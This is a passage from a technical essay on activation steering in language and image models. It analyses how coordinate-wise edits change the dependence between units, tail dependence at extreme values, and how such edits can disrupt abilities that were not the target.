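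Restricting an edit to a range can also reverse the order of a unit's values across tokens, as the previous section showed, which affects its dependence on other units. Suppose two units always have equal values, and the edit lowers only the first, by 3 when its value is from 0 to 8. The pair (−1, −1) stays the same, while (0, 0) becomes (−3, 0). From the first token to the second, the first unit now falls from −1 to −3 while the second unit rises from −1 to 0. Such reversals matter most when many tokens have values near the edge of the range.

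#### Ties, constants and random values

Clipping replaces all values beyond a limit with the limit. With an upper limit of 3, the hostile pairs (3, 4) and (4, 3) both become (3, 3), so later layers cannot recover which unit was higher. Ties also make the copula ambiguous. Alfonsi and Jourdain (2013) note in *A remark on the optimal transport between two probability measures* that a distribution fixes its copula only at ranks that the marginal distributions reach. The same ambiguity arises in *Counterfactual Analysis in Dynamic Latent-State Models* (Haugh and Singal, 2022), where a patient's condition takes one of seven values and infinitely many copulas fit the same probabilities. For units with ties, saying that two distributions have "the same copula" has to mean that at least one copula fits both.

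In the extreme case, an edit makes a unit constant, so its covariance with every other unit is zero. Det-zero does this when it sets a unit to its target mean, and AurA does it to any unit that it multiplies by zero. Any copula is compatible with a constant unit, so the edited activations don't show how that unit originally varied with the others.

Independent resampling replaces each unit's value with an independent random draw from that unit's marginal distribution. When applied to all units, it leaves every marginal distribution the same and turns the copula into the product copula. This is a useful control because it changes only the dependence between units, though it would be a poor way to steer a model. An increasing transport map instead changes the marginals and keeps the copula.

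#### Gates and selective edits

The mean shift changes no covariance only if it adds the same vector every time. DSAS, the method that scales an edit for each token, turns the shift βᵢ of unit i into hβᵢ, where h is the gate's value. The covariance of two edited units is then

Cov(Xᵢ, Xⱼ) + βⱼ Cov(Xᵢ, h) + βᵢ Cov(Xⱼ, h) + βᵢβⱼ Var(h).

If the gate h is 1 on a random half of the tokens and 0 on the rest, Var(h) is 0.25. Shifting both units by 2 wherever h is 1 adds 2 × 2 × 0.25 = 1 to their covariance, because both units increase on the same tokens. Similarly, a method that adds a constant vector only on text that a classifier has flagged as toxic leaves the covariances within that text unchanged but generally changes them across all text.

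These results all concern the edited layer. The next layer mixes edited and unedited units, so its copula can change even if the edit preserved the copula of the edited layer.

### The sum of separate distances is only a lower bound

LinEAS adds up the squared one-dimensional Wasserstein distances of all units. The squared distance between two joint distributions, W², works in the same way for whole vectors. It is the smallest possible average of ‖x − y‖² over all ways of pairing source vectors x with target vectors y. The cost of a pair splits into one term per unit,

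‖x − y‖² = (x₁ − y₁)² + ... + (x_d − y_d)²,

and so does the average over all pairs. No pairing can bring unit i's average below Wᵢ², the squared distance between its two marginal distributions, because Wᵢ² is already the minimum for that unit. Therefore

W₁² + W₂² + ... + W_d² ≤ W².

The two sides are equal only if one pairing of whole vectors is optimal for every unit at once. For a single unit, pairing values of equal rank is optimal. If source and target share a copula, each source vector can be paired with a target vector that has the same rank in every unit, so the two sides are equal. Alfonsi and Jourdain prove this case, and Abdellatif and colleagues also state the converse, that the two sides are equal only if the distributions share a copula. The converse is easy to see when the marginals are identical, because the sum on the left is then zero whatever the copulas are, but the distance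 between two different joint distributions is positive.

The hostile and polite pairs are such a case. The left side is 0. For the right side, each hostile pair has one polite pair at a squared distance of 1, and the others are at 5 or 9. The pairing with the smallest average squared distance matches (1, 2) with (1, 3), (2, 1) with (3, 1), (3, 4) with (2, 4) and (4, 3) with (4, 2), so W² is 1.

For given marginal distributions, a loss that sums one term per unit has the same value for every copula, whether the units' ranks always agree or always oppose each other. Minimising the loss at one layer therefore doesn't favour any particular dependence between units at that layer, although in LinEAS later layers can still influence it.

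The equality for a shared copula also depends on using squared distance. Alfonsi and Jourdain show that it can fail for measures of distance that do not split into one term per unit, such as the plain Euclidean distance ‖x − y‖. For any copula except the one in which all ranks agree, they construct two distributions that share it but for which pairing equal ranks is not optimal. The separate maps still produce the target distribution in that case, but they move activations farther on average than necessary.

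### The full transport map for Gaussian activations

If the activations are Gaussian, the joint transport map has an exact formula. Let m₁ and Σ₁ be the source's mean and covariance matrix, and m₂ and Σ₂ the target's. The map is

T(x) = m₂ + A(x − m₁), with

A = Σ₁^(−1/2) (Σ₁^(1/2) Σ₂ Σ₁^(1/2))^(1/2) Σ₁^(−1/2).

Σ^(1/2) is the symmetric matrix with no negative eigenvalues whose square is Σ, and Σ^(−1/2) is its inverse. To check the formula, write M for the factor in the middle. The covariance matrix after the edit is

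AΣ₁A = Σ₁^(−1/2) M² Σ₁^(−1/2) = Σ₂,

because M² = Σ₁^(1/2) Σ₂ Σ₁^(1/2). The edit therefore matches every variance and every covariance.

Singh and colleagues steer with this map and call the method MiMiC, short for "minimally modified counterfactuals". They derive it without assuming that activations are Gaussian. Among all edits of the form Wx + b that match the target's mean and covariance matrix, it changes the activations least in average squared distance. For Gaussian activations it also matches the whole joint distribution, because the mean and covariance matrix fully determine a Gaussian. For other distributions, the copula after the edit can still differ from the target's, for instance in how often two units reach extreme values together.

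The coordinate-wise counterpart uses only the means and standard deviations of each unit:

Tᵢ(xᵢ) = m₂ᵢ + (σ₂ᵢ / σ₁ᵢ)(xᵢ − m₁ᵢ).

In matrix form, this replaces A with a diagonal matrix D of standard deviation ratios. The two maps are the same exactly when source and target have the same correlations. In that case Σ₂ = DΣ₁D, and *Concept Heterogeneity-aware Representation Steering* notes that only one positive definite matrix can satisfy this equation, so A = D. If the standard deviations are also equal, D is the identity and only the mean shift remains. For this reason, *One Vector or Many?* (2026) describes difference-in-means steering as the optimal transport map between two Gaussians with equal covariances.

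#### A worked example

Two units could each have a standard normal distribution on both source and target text, but have a correlation of 0.9 on source text and 0.1 on target text. Both units would then be above their means on 43 per cent of source sentences but only 27 per cent of target sentences.

The coordinate-wise loss is zero before any edit, and the coordinate-wise map changes nothing. To find the joint distance, it helps to replace the two units by their scaled sum and difference,

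s = (x₁ + x₂)/√2 and t = (x₁ − x₂)/√2.

This is a rotation by 45 degrees combined with a reflection, which does not change distances. For a correlation of ρ, s has a variance of 1 + ρ, t has a variance of 1 − ρ, and the two are independent. The joint squared distance is now the sum of two one-dimensional ones, and for Gaussians with equal means each of these is the squared difference of the standard deviations:

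W² = (√1.9 − √1.1)² + (√0.1 − √0.9)² ≈ 0.109 + 0.400 ≈ 0.51.

Shifting the mean of one unit by about 0.71 standard deviations would produce the same distance. A coordinate-wise loss would capture all of that shift but none of the difference in correlation.

The full map multiplies s by √(1.1/1.9), or about 0.76, and t by √(0.9/0.1), which is 3. In terms of the original units, it is

new x₁ = 1.88x₁ − 1.12x₂,

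new x₂ = −1.12x₁ + 1.88x₂.

Each new value depends on both old ones. The units (0.3, −0.3) become (0.9, −0.9), while (0.3, 0.3) becomes about (0.23, 0.23).

The full map is also sensitive to sampling error, because source activations vary little in the direction of t and the map has to enlarge that variation by a factor of 3. If a small sample gives an estimate of 0.05 for the source variance in that direction, instead of the true 0.1, the factor rises to about 4.2 and the edited activations have twice the intended variance there. The problem is worse with thousands of units. A covariance matrix estimated from n sentences has a rank of at most n − 1, so for 2,304 units and a few hundred sentences, Σ₁^(−1/2) does not exist without some correction to the estimate. The coordinate-wise map avoids this by ignoring covariances.

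### The result depends on the choice of axes

A marginal distribution is the projection of the joint distribution onto one axis. Projecting onto any line through the origin gives the distribution of a weighted sum w₁x₁ + ... + w_dx_d. By the Cramér–Wold theorem, two joint distributions are equal if they have the same projection onto every such line. A method that matches marginals checks only d of these infinitely many lines.

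How many lines are enough depends on what is known about the distributions. Fraiman, Moreno and Ransford (2022) study elliptical distributions, a family that includes the Gaussians, in *A Cramér–Wold theorem for elliptical distributions*. They prove that (d² + d)/2 well-chosen lines are enough to tell two of them apart and that no smaller number is. For 2,304 units this comes to 2,655,360 lines, which is also the number of variances and covariances combined. One suitable set consists of the axes and, for each pair of axes, the diagonal between them. For Gaussians the reason is simple, because

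Var(Xᵢ + Xⱼ) = Var(Xᵢ) + Var(Xⱼ) + 2 Cov(Xᵢ, Xⱼ),

so the projection onto the diagonal supplies the covariance that the two axes leave open.

In general, matching projections onto a finite number of lines does not guarantee that two distributions are the same. Fraiman and colleagues point out that even when one distribution is Gaussian, a different one can match its projections on any given finite set of lines. Cholaquidis and Hernández-Banadik (2026) prove in *Weak convergence from projections along a positive-measure set of directions* that matching projections over a patch of directions with positive area on the sphere is sufficient, provided that the projections have finite moments that determine them. The d axes do not meet the area requirement because they are isolated points on the sphere.

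The choice of axes affects the edits too. Suppose that R is a rotation, so that Rx describes the same activation vector in new coordinates. A mean shift becomes

R(x + b) = Rx + Rb,

which again adds a constant to each coordinate. The mean shift is therefore coordinate-wise whatever the axes are. Stretching each unit with a diagonal matrix D, on the other hand, becomes multiplication by RDR⁻¹ in the new coordinates, and this matrix is usually not diagonal.

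In the worked example, the coordinate-wise map does nothing along the original axes and leaves the correlation at 0.9, but along the axes s and t it scales by factors of 0.76 and 3 and reproduces the target's joint distribution exactly. Such axes exist for any two Gaussians with full-rank covariance matrices, because the symmetric matrix A only stretches along a set of perpendicular directions, and the stretch in each direction equals the ratio of the standard deviations. MiMiC is thus a coordinate-wise edit along axes computed from the data. Finding those axes requires estimates of both covariance matrices, which coordinate-wise methods are meant to avoid.

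Some axes in a neural network are more meaningful to edit separately than others. A layer's neurons pass through a nonlinear function one at a time, so each has a distinct role in the computation. The axes of the residual stream are more arbitrary. In many transformer designs, rotating the residual stream and adjusting the weights that read from it and write to it would produce a model with exactly the same outputs. A mean shift fitted to the rotated model would have the same effect as before, but Linear-AcT would generally produce a different edit. The published experiments also differ in which axes they use. According to *Steering by Influence*, Linear-AcT edited the outputs of normalisation layers in Gemma, but in Llama it edited the outputs of the matrices that lead into and out of the neurons.

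## How do units in trained networks depend on one another, above all at extreme values?

An edit that keeps the order of each unit's values also keeps the copula, so any mismatch it leaves depends on how the units varied together before the edit. Correlation summarises this dependence over the whole range of values. Extreme values need a separate measure because a neuron often responds to a concept with unusually high values, and one concept can drive several neurons at once. In image networks, high values of different units appear to coincide more often than expected by chance. There appears to be no published measurement of this kind for language models, and the evidence is indirect.

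### Tail dependence

Choose a small share q, such as 1 per cent, and count a unit's value as extreme if it is among the highest q of that unit's values. The tail dependence at level q is the probability that one unit is extreme when the other is:

λ_U(q) = P(both units are in their highest share q) / q.

The coefficient of upper tail dependence, λ_U, is the limit of this number as q shrinks to zero. The lower coefficient, λ_L, does the same for the lowest values. Both follow from the copula C alone:

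λ_U = limit of (2q − 1 + C(1 − q, 1 − q)) / q,

λ_L = limit of C(q, q) / q.

*Factor Copula Models for Replicated Spatial Data* (Krupskii, Huser and Genton, 2015) uses these limits together with the version at a fixed q, the only one we can estimate directly from data. λ_U(q) equals q and its limit is 0 if two units are independent, and both equal 1 if the units' ranks always agree.

Distributions with the same correlation can have different limits. The table compares the Gaussian and the heavier-tailed Student's t with 4 degrees of freedom, both at a correlation of 0.5.

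| Highest share q | Independent units | Gaussian copula | t copula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.05 | 0.24 | 0.34 |
| 1% | 0.01 | 0.13 | 0.29 |
| 0.1% | 0.001 | 0.05 | 0.26 |
| limit | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

The Gaussian coefficient is 0 for any correlation below 1, while the t coefficient is about 0.08 even at a correlation of 0. Malevergne and Sornette (2002) warn in *Tail Dependence of Factor Models* that a coefficient of 0 does not mean that extremes occur independently. In the Gaussian column, both units are in their top 1 per cent at the same time 13 times as often as independent units would be.

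The rows that best separate the two copulas need the most data. Among 10,000 tokens, each unit has only ten values in its top 0.1 per cent. On average, both units would be that extreme on 0.5 tokens under the Gaussian copula and on 2.6 under the t copula. A few hundred sentences, the usual sample for fitting a steering edit, are too few to distinguish the two copulas. Fitting a flexible model does not necessarily help. In *Neural Likelihoods via Cumulative Distribution Functions* (2018), a copula model and a mixture of Gaussians both missed the tail dependence in data from a t distribution with 2 degrees of freedom.

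### Why units that share a feature become extreme together

The t distribution arises from a simple mechanism. Draw two correlated Gaussian numbers W₁ and W₂ and multiply both by the same random scale R. Whenever R is very large, both products are likely to be large in absolute value. *Extremal dependence of random scale constructions* (2018) derives the coefficient for the case in which P(R > r) falls like r^(−α) and W₁ and W₂ have lighter tails:

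λ_U = average of min(W₁^α / E[W₁^α], W₂^α / E[W₂^α]),

where E denotes an average and negative values of W₁ and W₂ count as zero. With α = 4 and a correlation of 0.5, this gives the 0.25 in the table.

In a network, the common cause is more likely to be something added to both units. A feature is a property of the input that the network tracks, such as the presence of a colour word. If V is the strength of a feature that two units share, and Z₁ and Z₂ are everything else that affects them, then

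X₁ = Z₁ + V and X₂ = Z₂ + V.

Krupskii and colleagues studied this factor model for temperatures at different places, with V as a common influence. They took Z₁ and Z₂ to be standard Gaussians with correlation ρ, independent of V. The coefficient then depends on how fast the probability that V exceeds v falls as v grows. If that probability falls roughly like exp(−θv^k), there are three cases.

| Tail of the shared feature | λ_U |
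|---|---|
| k below 1, or a power law | 1 |
| k = 1 (exponential) | 2Φ(−θ√((1 − ρ)/2)) |
| k above 1 (including the Gaussian, k = 2) | 0 |

Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard Gaussian. For an exponential feature with θ = 1 and uncorrelated noise, the coefficient is 0.48.

Whether both units pass a high threshold together depends on how far V overshoots it relative to the noise. If V has a tail heavier than exponential, the typical overshoot grows with the threshold and eventually becomes much larger than the noise, so both units pass together. If V is exponential, the overshoot averages 1/θ at any threshold, and noise of a similar size can keep one unit below the threshold. If the tail is lighter, the overshoot shrinks towards zero, and the noise determines which unit passes.

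Malevergne and Sornette reach a different conclusion about the exponential case. They state that any factor with a tail lighter than a power law gives a coefficient of 0, whatever the noise. That cannot be right in general, because without noise a unit would simply copy the factor and always be extreme with it. Their formula for power-law tails is still useful, since it allows the noise to have a tail as heavy as the feature's. Let X = βY + ε, where the feature Y and the noise ε both follow t distributions with ν degrees of freedom, and the noise has scale σ relative to the feature. The coefficient between unit and feature is

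λ = 1 / (1 + (σ/β)^ν).

With ν = 4, the coefficient is 0.5 if β equals σ and 0.94 if β is twice σ. If the noise has a heavier tail than the feature, the coefficient falls to 0, and most of the unit's extreme values come from the noise. *Investigating Extreme Dependences* implies this by requiring that the noise not have a heavier tail than the factor.

### Several features in overlapping units

Networks seem to represent more features than they have units by letting features overlap, an arrangement that researchers call superposition. One unit then responds to several unrelated features, and one feature drives several units. Boulin and Bücher (2025), in *Structured linear factor models for tail dependence*, analyse a model that fits this description. Each unit is a weighted sum of K features plus noise with a lighter tail:

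Xⱼ = Aⱼ₁Z₁ + Aⱼ₂Z₂ + ... + AⱼKZK + noise.

No weight is negative, all features have the same power-law tail with exponent α, and no two features tend to be extreme together. Feature a then accounts for a share

sⱼₐ = Aⱼₐ^α / (Aⱼ₁^α + ... + AⱼK^α)

of unit j's extreme values, and the coefficient for two units is the sum over all features of the smaller of their two shares.

For example, suppose α is 3 and both units respond to colour words. The first has a weight of 2 on colour and 1 on music, and the second has a weight of 1 on colour and 2 on law. Colour accounts for 8/9 of the first unit's extremes but only 1/9 of the second's, so the coefficient is 1/9, or 0.11. If the features are independent with equal variance and the noise is negligible, the correlation is 0.4. If each unit instead has a weight of 2 on colour and √6 on its other feature, the correlation is still 0.4, but the coefficient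 rises to 0.35.

This formula does not cover negative weights, which real networks can have. A feature that raises one unit and lowers another makes them extreme in opposite directions, and neither λ_U nor λ_L measures this dependence.

Real features may also be absent from most text. Suppose that two units are independent standard Gaussians, except that a feature adds 10 to both on 1 per cent of tokens. Their correlation is about 0.5. The top 1 per cent of each unit's values come almost entirely from tokens with the feature, so λ_U(1%) is close to 1. But among those tokens the units vary independently, so λ_U(0.01%) is only 0.01 and the limit is 0. The units are therefore formally tail independent, although almost every noticeable extreme of one is an extreme of the other. For an edit that acts on ordinary text, the value at 1 per cent matters more than the limit.

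### Evidence from image networks

Chapman and Farvardin (2024), in *Why CNN Features Are not Gaussian*, measured the marginal distributions and copulas of activations in convolutional networks, an older type of image classifier. They tested ResNet-18, ResNet-50 and VGG-19 on images from MNIST, CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Imagenette2.

They first compared five standard shapes for each unit's marginal distribution. After the first layer, the uniform and Gaussian distributions fitted very poorly, while the gamma and Weibull distributions fitted best. The Weibull distribution is

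F(x) = 1 − exp(−(θx)^k) for x ≥ 0.

Chapman and Farvardin fitted this formula to the top 1 per cent of values and report, based on θ, that the tails grow longer with depth. But θ only sets the scale (halving every activation would double it), while the exponent k sets the weight of the tail. Their thresholds, 0.5 for a Gaussian-like tail and 1 for an exponential one, would make sense for 1/k. If the reported values are 1/k, the deep layers have k below 1, the range in which a shared feature with such a tail, plus Gaussian noise, gives a coefficient of 1. If the values are θ, they don't measure tail weight. Either way, the histograms show long tails in the deeper layers.

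Chapman and Farvardin estimated the copula by modeling the density of the ranks as a sum of smooth curves. In ResNet-18 on Imagenette2, the first two layers still reflected the distribution of input pixels. In later layers, randomly chosen pairs of units showed a concentration of density where both units are at their highest. Chapman and Farvardin describe the units as uncorrelated in their normal range but highly correlated in the tail. They suggest two causes: neurons that respond to several concepts and the statistics of natural images. The first matches the overlapping-feature model.

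The plots show that high values coincide, but they cannot establish that the probability of both units being in their top share q, divided by q, has a positive limit as q goes to 0. The plotted density is a finite sum of smooth curves, so it is finite at the corner where both values are highest. The probability computed from it is therefore at most proportional to q², and its ratio to q must go to 0 whatever the true copula is. A Gaussian copula with positive correlation would also have extra density in that corner, but it would have the same amount in the opposite corner.

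They also tested how well each copula predicted held-out data. The table gives the loss in ResNet-18 on Imagenette2, where lower is better. The Legendre and Fourier rows show their own method with two sets of curves, and the Clayton and Gumbel copulas are standard one-parameter families. The independence row, added for comparison, is ln 4, the loss of a uniform density over pairs of ranks that each run from −1 to 1.

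| Copula | L0 | L1 | L2 | L3 | L4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legendre | 1.188 | 1.376 | 1.379 | 1.382 | 1.371 |
| Fourier | 1.188 | 1.375 | 1.380 | 1.383 | 1.372 |
| Independence | 1.386 | 1.386 | 1.386 | 1.386 | 1.386 |
| Clayton | 1.447 | 1.476 | 1.476 | 1.481 | 1.463 |
| Gumbel | 1.475 | 1.484 | 1.485 | 1.489 | 1.481 |

(The appendix describes groups of four units, but losses this close to ln 4 only make sense for pairs.)

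After L0, the best copula lowers the loss by only 0.004 to 0.015 relative to assuming independence. Dependence in the tail could still be strong, because extremes are rare. If two units were both in their top 1 per cent 20 times as often as independent units, and were otherwise unrelated, modelling this would lower the loss by only about 0.004. But a Gaussian copula would produce the same gain with a correlation of 0.09, and a gain of 0.015 with a correlation of 0.17. Chapman and Farvardin did not include a Gaussian or t copula, so we cannot tell from their comparison whether the gains reflect tail dependence or weak ordinary correlation.

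The standard families do worse than independence at every layer, even though each includes independence as a special or limiting case. Their parameters came from rank correlations rather than from minimising this loss, so the result probably reflects the fitting procedure more than the activations.

#### The clipping test

Chapman and Farvardin also changed activations and measured classification accuracy. Setting the highest values to zero destroyed accuracy, while removing low ones did little harm. Clipping the highest values at a limit hurt accuracy more than setting an equal number of randomly chosen activations to zero.

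These networks therefore rely heavily on high values to classify images. The test does not show that it matters whether units reach high values together, because clipping also changes each unit's marginal distribution. Clipping could reduce accuracy just as much in a network whose units reached their extremes independently.

Heavy tails are also unnecessary for good accuracy. Eftekhari and Papyan (2025), in *On the Importance of Gaussianizing Representations*, trained image networks with a layer that pushes each unit towards a Gaussian distribution and adds noise during training. Accuracy rose from 62.0 to 65.8 per cent for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100, and from 71.5 to 75.3 per cent for a vision transformer on ImageNet. Part of the gain may come from the noise, but the result suggests that heavy tails depend on how a network is trained, and that findings from one architecture may not carry over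 to another.

### Evidence from language models

No one appears to have published an estimate of a copula or a tail dependence coefficient for the activations of a transformer, the type of network behind current language models. The tools exist, and *Mixed vine copula flows for flexible modelling of neural dependencies* (2022) applied them to neurons recorded in the visual cortex of mice and found tail dependence. In language models, researchers have measured correlation, co-activation and one case of joint extremes.

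#### Massive activations

A few units of the residual stream take very large values at a few tokens, often the first token of the text. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026) studied these massive activations in the Llama and Qwen families. The affected units spike together, and the ratios between their values stay nearly constant. In Llama 2 7B, the spikes appear in the second of 32 layers and persist until a block near the end adds values of the opposite sign.

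Sun and colleagues trace the spikes to a feed-forward block, the part of a layer that contains the neurons. For each affected unit k, its output is approximately

λₖ(s · h)²,

where h is the block's input vector, s is a direction that all the affected units share, and λₖ is a constant for each unit. When h lines up with s, all these units become extreme at once, in ratios set by the constants λₖ. This is a factor model with a single shared factor and hardly any noise.

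Mao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models*, dispute part of this explanation. The explanation assumes that the neurons' nonlinear function has almost no effect, which was approximately true in only one of the six models they examined. They attribute the spikes to a single unit in the block's input. In Llama-3.2-1B this is unit 894, which had a value of 8.8 on a token with massive activations, while every other unit was below 2 in absolute value. To test its role, they fed the block random vectors with heavy-tailed values. Massive activations appeared in the output when they moved the largest value to unit 894, but not when they moved it to unit 0 or unit 1742.

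In both accounts, one number controls the whole group, and the output grows with the square of that number. Squaring a shared factor makes its tail heavier, turning a Gaussian tail (k = 2) into an exponential one (k = 1). In the additive model, this changes the coefficient from 0 to a positive value. Normalisation bounds the size of the block's input, so in a real network this describes a range of high values, not a true limit.

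Massive activations are a poor guide to how units respond to ordinary concepts. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) found that their direction in Qwen3-4B hardly changes between inputs, so they carry little information about the text. Sun and colleagues also suppressed them by changing the architecture, without making the model worse at predicting text. Large values also do not always mean tail dependence. *Not a nuisance but a useful heuristic* (2025) distinguishes massive activations, which occur at particular tokens, from outlier dimensions, which are large on most inputs. Ranking a unit's values removes its usual level, so two units that are always large need not reach their extremes together.

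#### Ordinary neurons and features

Neurons that respond to related content tend to vary together. *Emergent Semantic Role Understanding in Language Models* (2026) examined neurons selective for semantic roles, such as who performs an action and who undergoes it. Pairs selective for the same role had an average correlation of 0.24, against 0.10 for pairs selective for different roles. The paper selected these neurons with principal component analysis, which looks for units that vary together, so the selection itself may have raised the correlation within roles. The averages also cover the whole range of values, so they don't show how strongly the neurons depend on one another at the extremes.

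Units with low correlations can still depend on one another at extreme values. *A Single-Layer Model Can Do Language Modeling* (2026) reports an average absolute correlation of 0.027 between the 2,496 units of a model's state and calls the units nearly independent. Low correlation does not establish independence, since a t copula with a correlation of 0 still has tail dependence. The model is also not a transformer, so the result may not apply to transformers.

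Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, provide evidence that high values matter in Gemma 3. They kept only the most strongly active neurons of a layer, around 50 per token. With a trained linear correction, the reduced layer preserved the model's predictions better than transcoders, which are learned replacements for such layers, but without the correction it did poorly. This is consistent with neurons having heavy tails and much of their effect coming from those tails, but the experiment did not measure tail weight. The neurons' design would tend to produce such tails, because each neuron multiplies two projections of its input, and at high values the product behaves much like the squared term behind massive activations.

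In one of their case studies, Gemma 3 4B activated three neurons in layer 22 when it translated the Russian word for "red". Each of these neurons also responds to other things. A single feature thus raised three overlapping units at once, as in the model of Boulin and Bücher, though one example cannot show how often this happens.

That model also assumes that the features themselves rarely become extreme together. Levinson (2026), in *MetaSAEs*, offers a rough check in GPT-2 large. A sparse autoencoder, a network trained to rewrite each activation vector as a sum of a few learned features, supplied 20,480 features, of which about 64 were active per token. For each pair, Levinson computed φ, the correlation between the two features' on-off patterns. If both features are active on a share p of tokens, the probability that one is active when the other is equals

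p + φ(1 − p),

which is the tail dependence at level p if "active" means being in the highest share p. The average absolute φ over about 209 million pairs was 0.0023. At the average rate of 0.3 per cent, a positive φ of that size raises the probability only from 0.3 to 0.5 per cent. The average pair of features is thus almost independent, although an average over so many pairs could hide thousands that are strongly linked. Almost independent features are compatible with strongly dependent units, because the dependence between units comes from the features they share.

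#### Networks with random weights

Vladimirova, Arbel and Girard (2021), in *Dependence between Bayesian neural network units*, studied networks before training, with random weights that are symmetric around zero and independent between units. They proved that two units in the same layer of such a network have zero correlation and zero rank correlation. From the second layer on, the units can still be dependent, and they exceed a high threshold together at least as often as independent units would. This is because the size of the previous layer's activations sets the spread of both units, although the two are independent once those activations are given. In simulations with 2, 5 and 10 units per layer, the dependence weakened as the layers became wider.

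Nica and Ortmann (2026), in *Para-Gaussian Approximations of Random Deep Neural Networks*, quantify this with fourth cumulants, which measure one kind of departure from a Gaussian distribution. For two different units with zero correlation, the relevant cumulant is the covariance of their squares. It equals the variance of the random scale they share. For a common type of network with n units per layer, their approximation for a single unit implies a value of about

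(1 + 5/n)^ℓ − 1

at layer ℓ. With 100 units per layer, this is 0.48 at layer 8, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.14 between the squares of two uncorrelated units. Dependence of this kind grows with depth and shrinks with width.

The randomness in these results comes from drawing new weights, but a trained model has fixed weights and varying input text. The same mechanism could operate across texts if some inputs produced larger activations throughout a layer. However, many language models normalise each activation vector to a fixed length before passing it to the next block. This removes the common scale from the block's input but not from the residual stream, where many steering methods make their edits.

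## How can a change in the joint distribution harm an ability that was not the target?

Each unit in the next layer takes a weighted sum of the current units as input, and how much that sum varies depends on how the current units vary together. An edit can therefore keep every unit within its usual range but push a sum that another ability relies on far outside the sum's usual range. Whether this harms the ability depends on which sums the later layers compute and how those layers respond to unusual values.

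### Two units read by their difference

Suppose two units each have mean 0 and variance 1, their correlation is 0.9, and a unit in the next layer reads their difference, X₁ − X₂. The difference might track whether a quotation is still open, while the edit aims only to make the text more polite. For any weights w₁ and w₂,

Var(w₁X₁ + w₂X₂) = w₁² Var(X₁) + w₂² Var(X₂) + 2w₁w₂ Cov(X₁, X₂).

With weights 1 and −1, the variance is 1 + 1 − 1.8 = 0.2. The two units mostly cancel, leaving a small signal.

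If an edit doubles the first unit, the variance of the readout becomes 4 + 1 − 3.6 = 1.4, seven times its original value. The edit preserves the copula and even the correlation, but the units cancel less completely because their sizes no longer match. Multiplying the first unit by 0.4, as AurA might, also raises the variance of the readout, to 0.44, although the unit itself varies less. Resampling the units independently leaves both marginal distributions unchanged but removes the covariance, which raises the variance of the readout to 2.

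Both edits also degrade the original signal. The new readout has a correlation of only 0.57 with the old one after the doubling, and 0 after resampling. The effect is different for a unit that reads the sum X₁ + X₂. The variance of the sum rises from 3.8 to 8.6 after the doubling but falls from 3.8 to 2 after resampling.

Statisticians encountered the resampling problem when they shuffled one column of a dataset to measure how much a model relies on it. *Unrestricted Permutation forces Extrapolation* (2019) explains that when columns depend on one another, shuffling makes the model predict for combinations of values far from its training data. Each column keeps its original marginal distribution, but some of the combinations are impossible. *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations* (2026) mentions retired children as an example.

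### Mahalanobis distance

A mean shift changes no variance or covariance, so the variance of the difference stays at 0.2. Raising both units by 1 also leaves the mean of the difference unchanged. Raising the first unit by 1 and lowering the second by 1 moves each by one standard deviation, which looks normal for either unit alone, but it moves the difference by 2, or about 4.5 of its own standard deviations. If the units are Gaussian, the difference exceeds 2 on about 4 tokens in a million before this edit and on half of all tokens after it.

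The Mahalanobis distance captures this contrast. For an activation vector x, a mean m and a covariance matrix Σ, it is

D(x) = √((x − m)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − m)).

*Genesis Steering* (2026) expands the squared distance along the principal axes of the activations, the perpendicular directions in which they vary independently of one another to first order, that is, without correlation:

D² = c₁²/λ₁ + c₂²/λ₂ + ... + c_d²/λ_d,

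where cⱼ is the deviation from the mean along axis j and λⱼ is the variance along it. As in the earlier Gaussian example with a correlation of 0.9, the variance is 1.9 along the direction of the sum and 0.1 along that of the difference. Both shifts have a squared length of 2. Moving the units in opposite directions gives D = √(2/0.1), or about 4.5, and moving them together gives D = √(2/1.9), or about 1.

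The Mahalanobis distance of a shift is also the largest number of standard deviations by which the shift moves any weighted sum of the units. In the example, the most affected weighted sum is the difference. A large distance therefore means that some possible readout moves far, but the network may not compute that readout.

A shift can preserve the copula exactly and still move activations to values the model has never produced, because the copula depends only on the values' ranks. The risk arises when the experimenter uses more strength than is needed to reach the target mean, applies the vector to unrelated text, or steers between groups of activations that lie on a curve. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) tested the last case with questions such as which day comes four days after Monday. Natural activations lay near a curved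 surface, or manifold. Straight steering paths ran far from it, while paths along it gave outputs more like those of the unedited model. *Why Steering Works* (2026) models capability loss as a decay that grows as steering moves activations off the manifold, but it assumes this link rather than demonstrating it.

### How nonlinear parts turn unusual values into wrong computations

If everything after the edit were linear, the average output would depend only on the average activations. Resampling units would add noise but no systematic error, and a mean shift would add the same constant to every output. Nonlinear parts of the network make the average output also depend on variances and covariances.

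The table continues the example with Gaussian units. The neuron computes ReLU(X₁ − X₂ − 1), where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, so the neuron is active only when X₁ − X₂ exceeds 1. The last column shows the average output of the simplest kind of gate, X₁ × X₂.

| Edit | Copula | Mean of difference | Variance of difference | Neuron active | Average product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | original | 0 | 0.2 | 1.3% | 0.9 |
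| Double the first unit | same | 0 | 1.4 | 20% | 1.8 |
| Resample independently | independent | 0 | 2 | 24% | 0 |
| Raise both by 1 | same | 0 | 0.2 | 1.3% | 1.9 |
| Raise the first by 1, lower the second by 1 | same | 2 | 0.2 | 98.7% | −0.1 |

A neuron that should respond to one token in 80 now responds to one in four or five, or to nearly all of them. The gate multiplies the two units, so its average output equals their covariance plus the product of their means, and removing the covariance changes that average. Raising both units by 1 doesn't affect the neuron but doubles the gate's average output, so an edit that is safe for one readout can still change another.

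Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, give a general formula for how changes to different parts of an activation interact. They study activation patching, which replaces one component's activation with its value on another prompt. If δ_M is the change in that component and δ_B the change in everything that bypasses it, the part of the effect due to neither alone is

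δ_Mᵀ H δ_B,

where H is the average matrix of second derivatives of the later layers. The interaction is zero if those layers are affine, meaning linear plus a constant, and it can grow with the size of either change. In GPT-2 small, it grew roughly in proportion to the edit for six attention heads with different roles.

#### Normalisation

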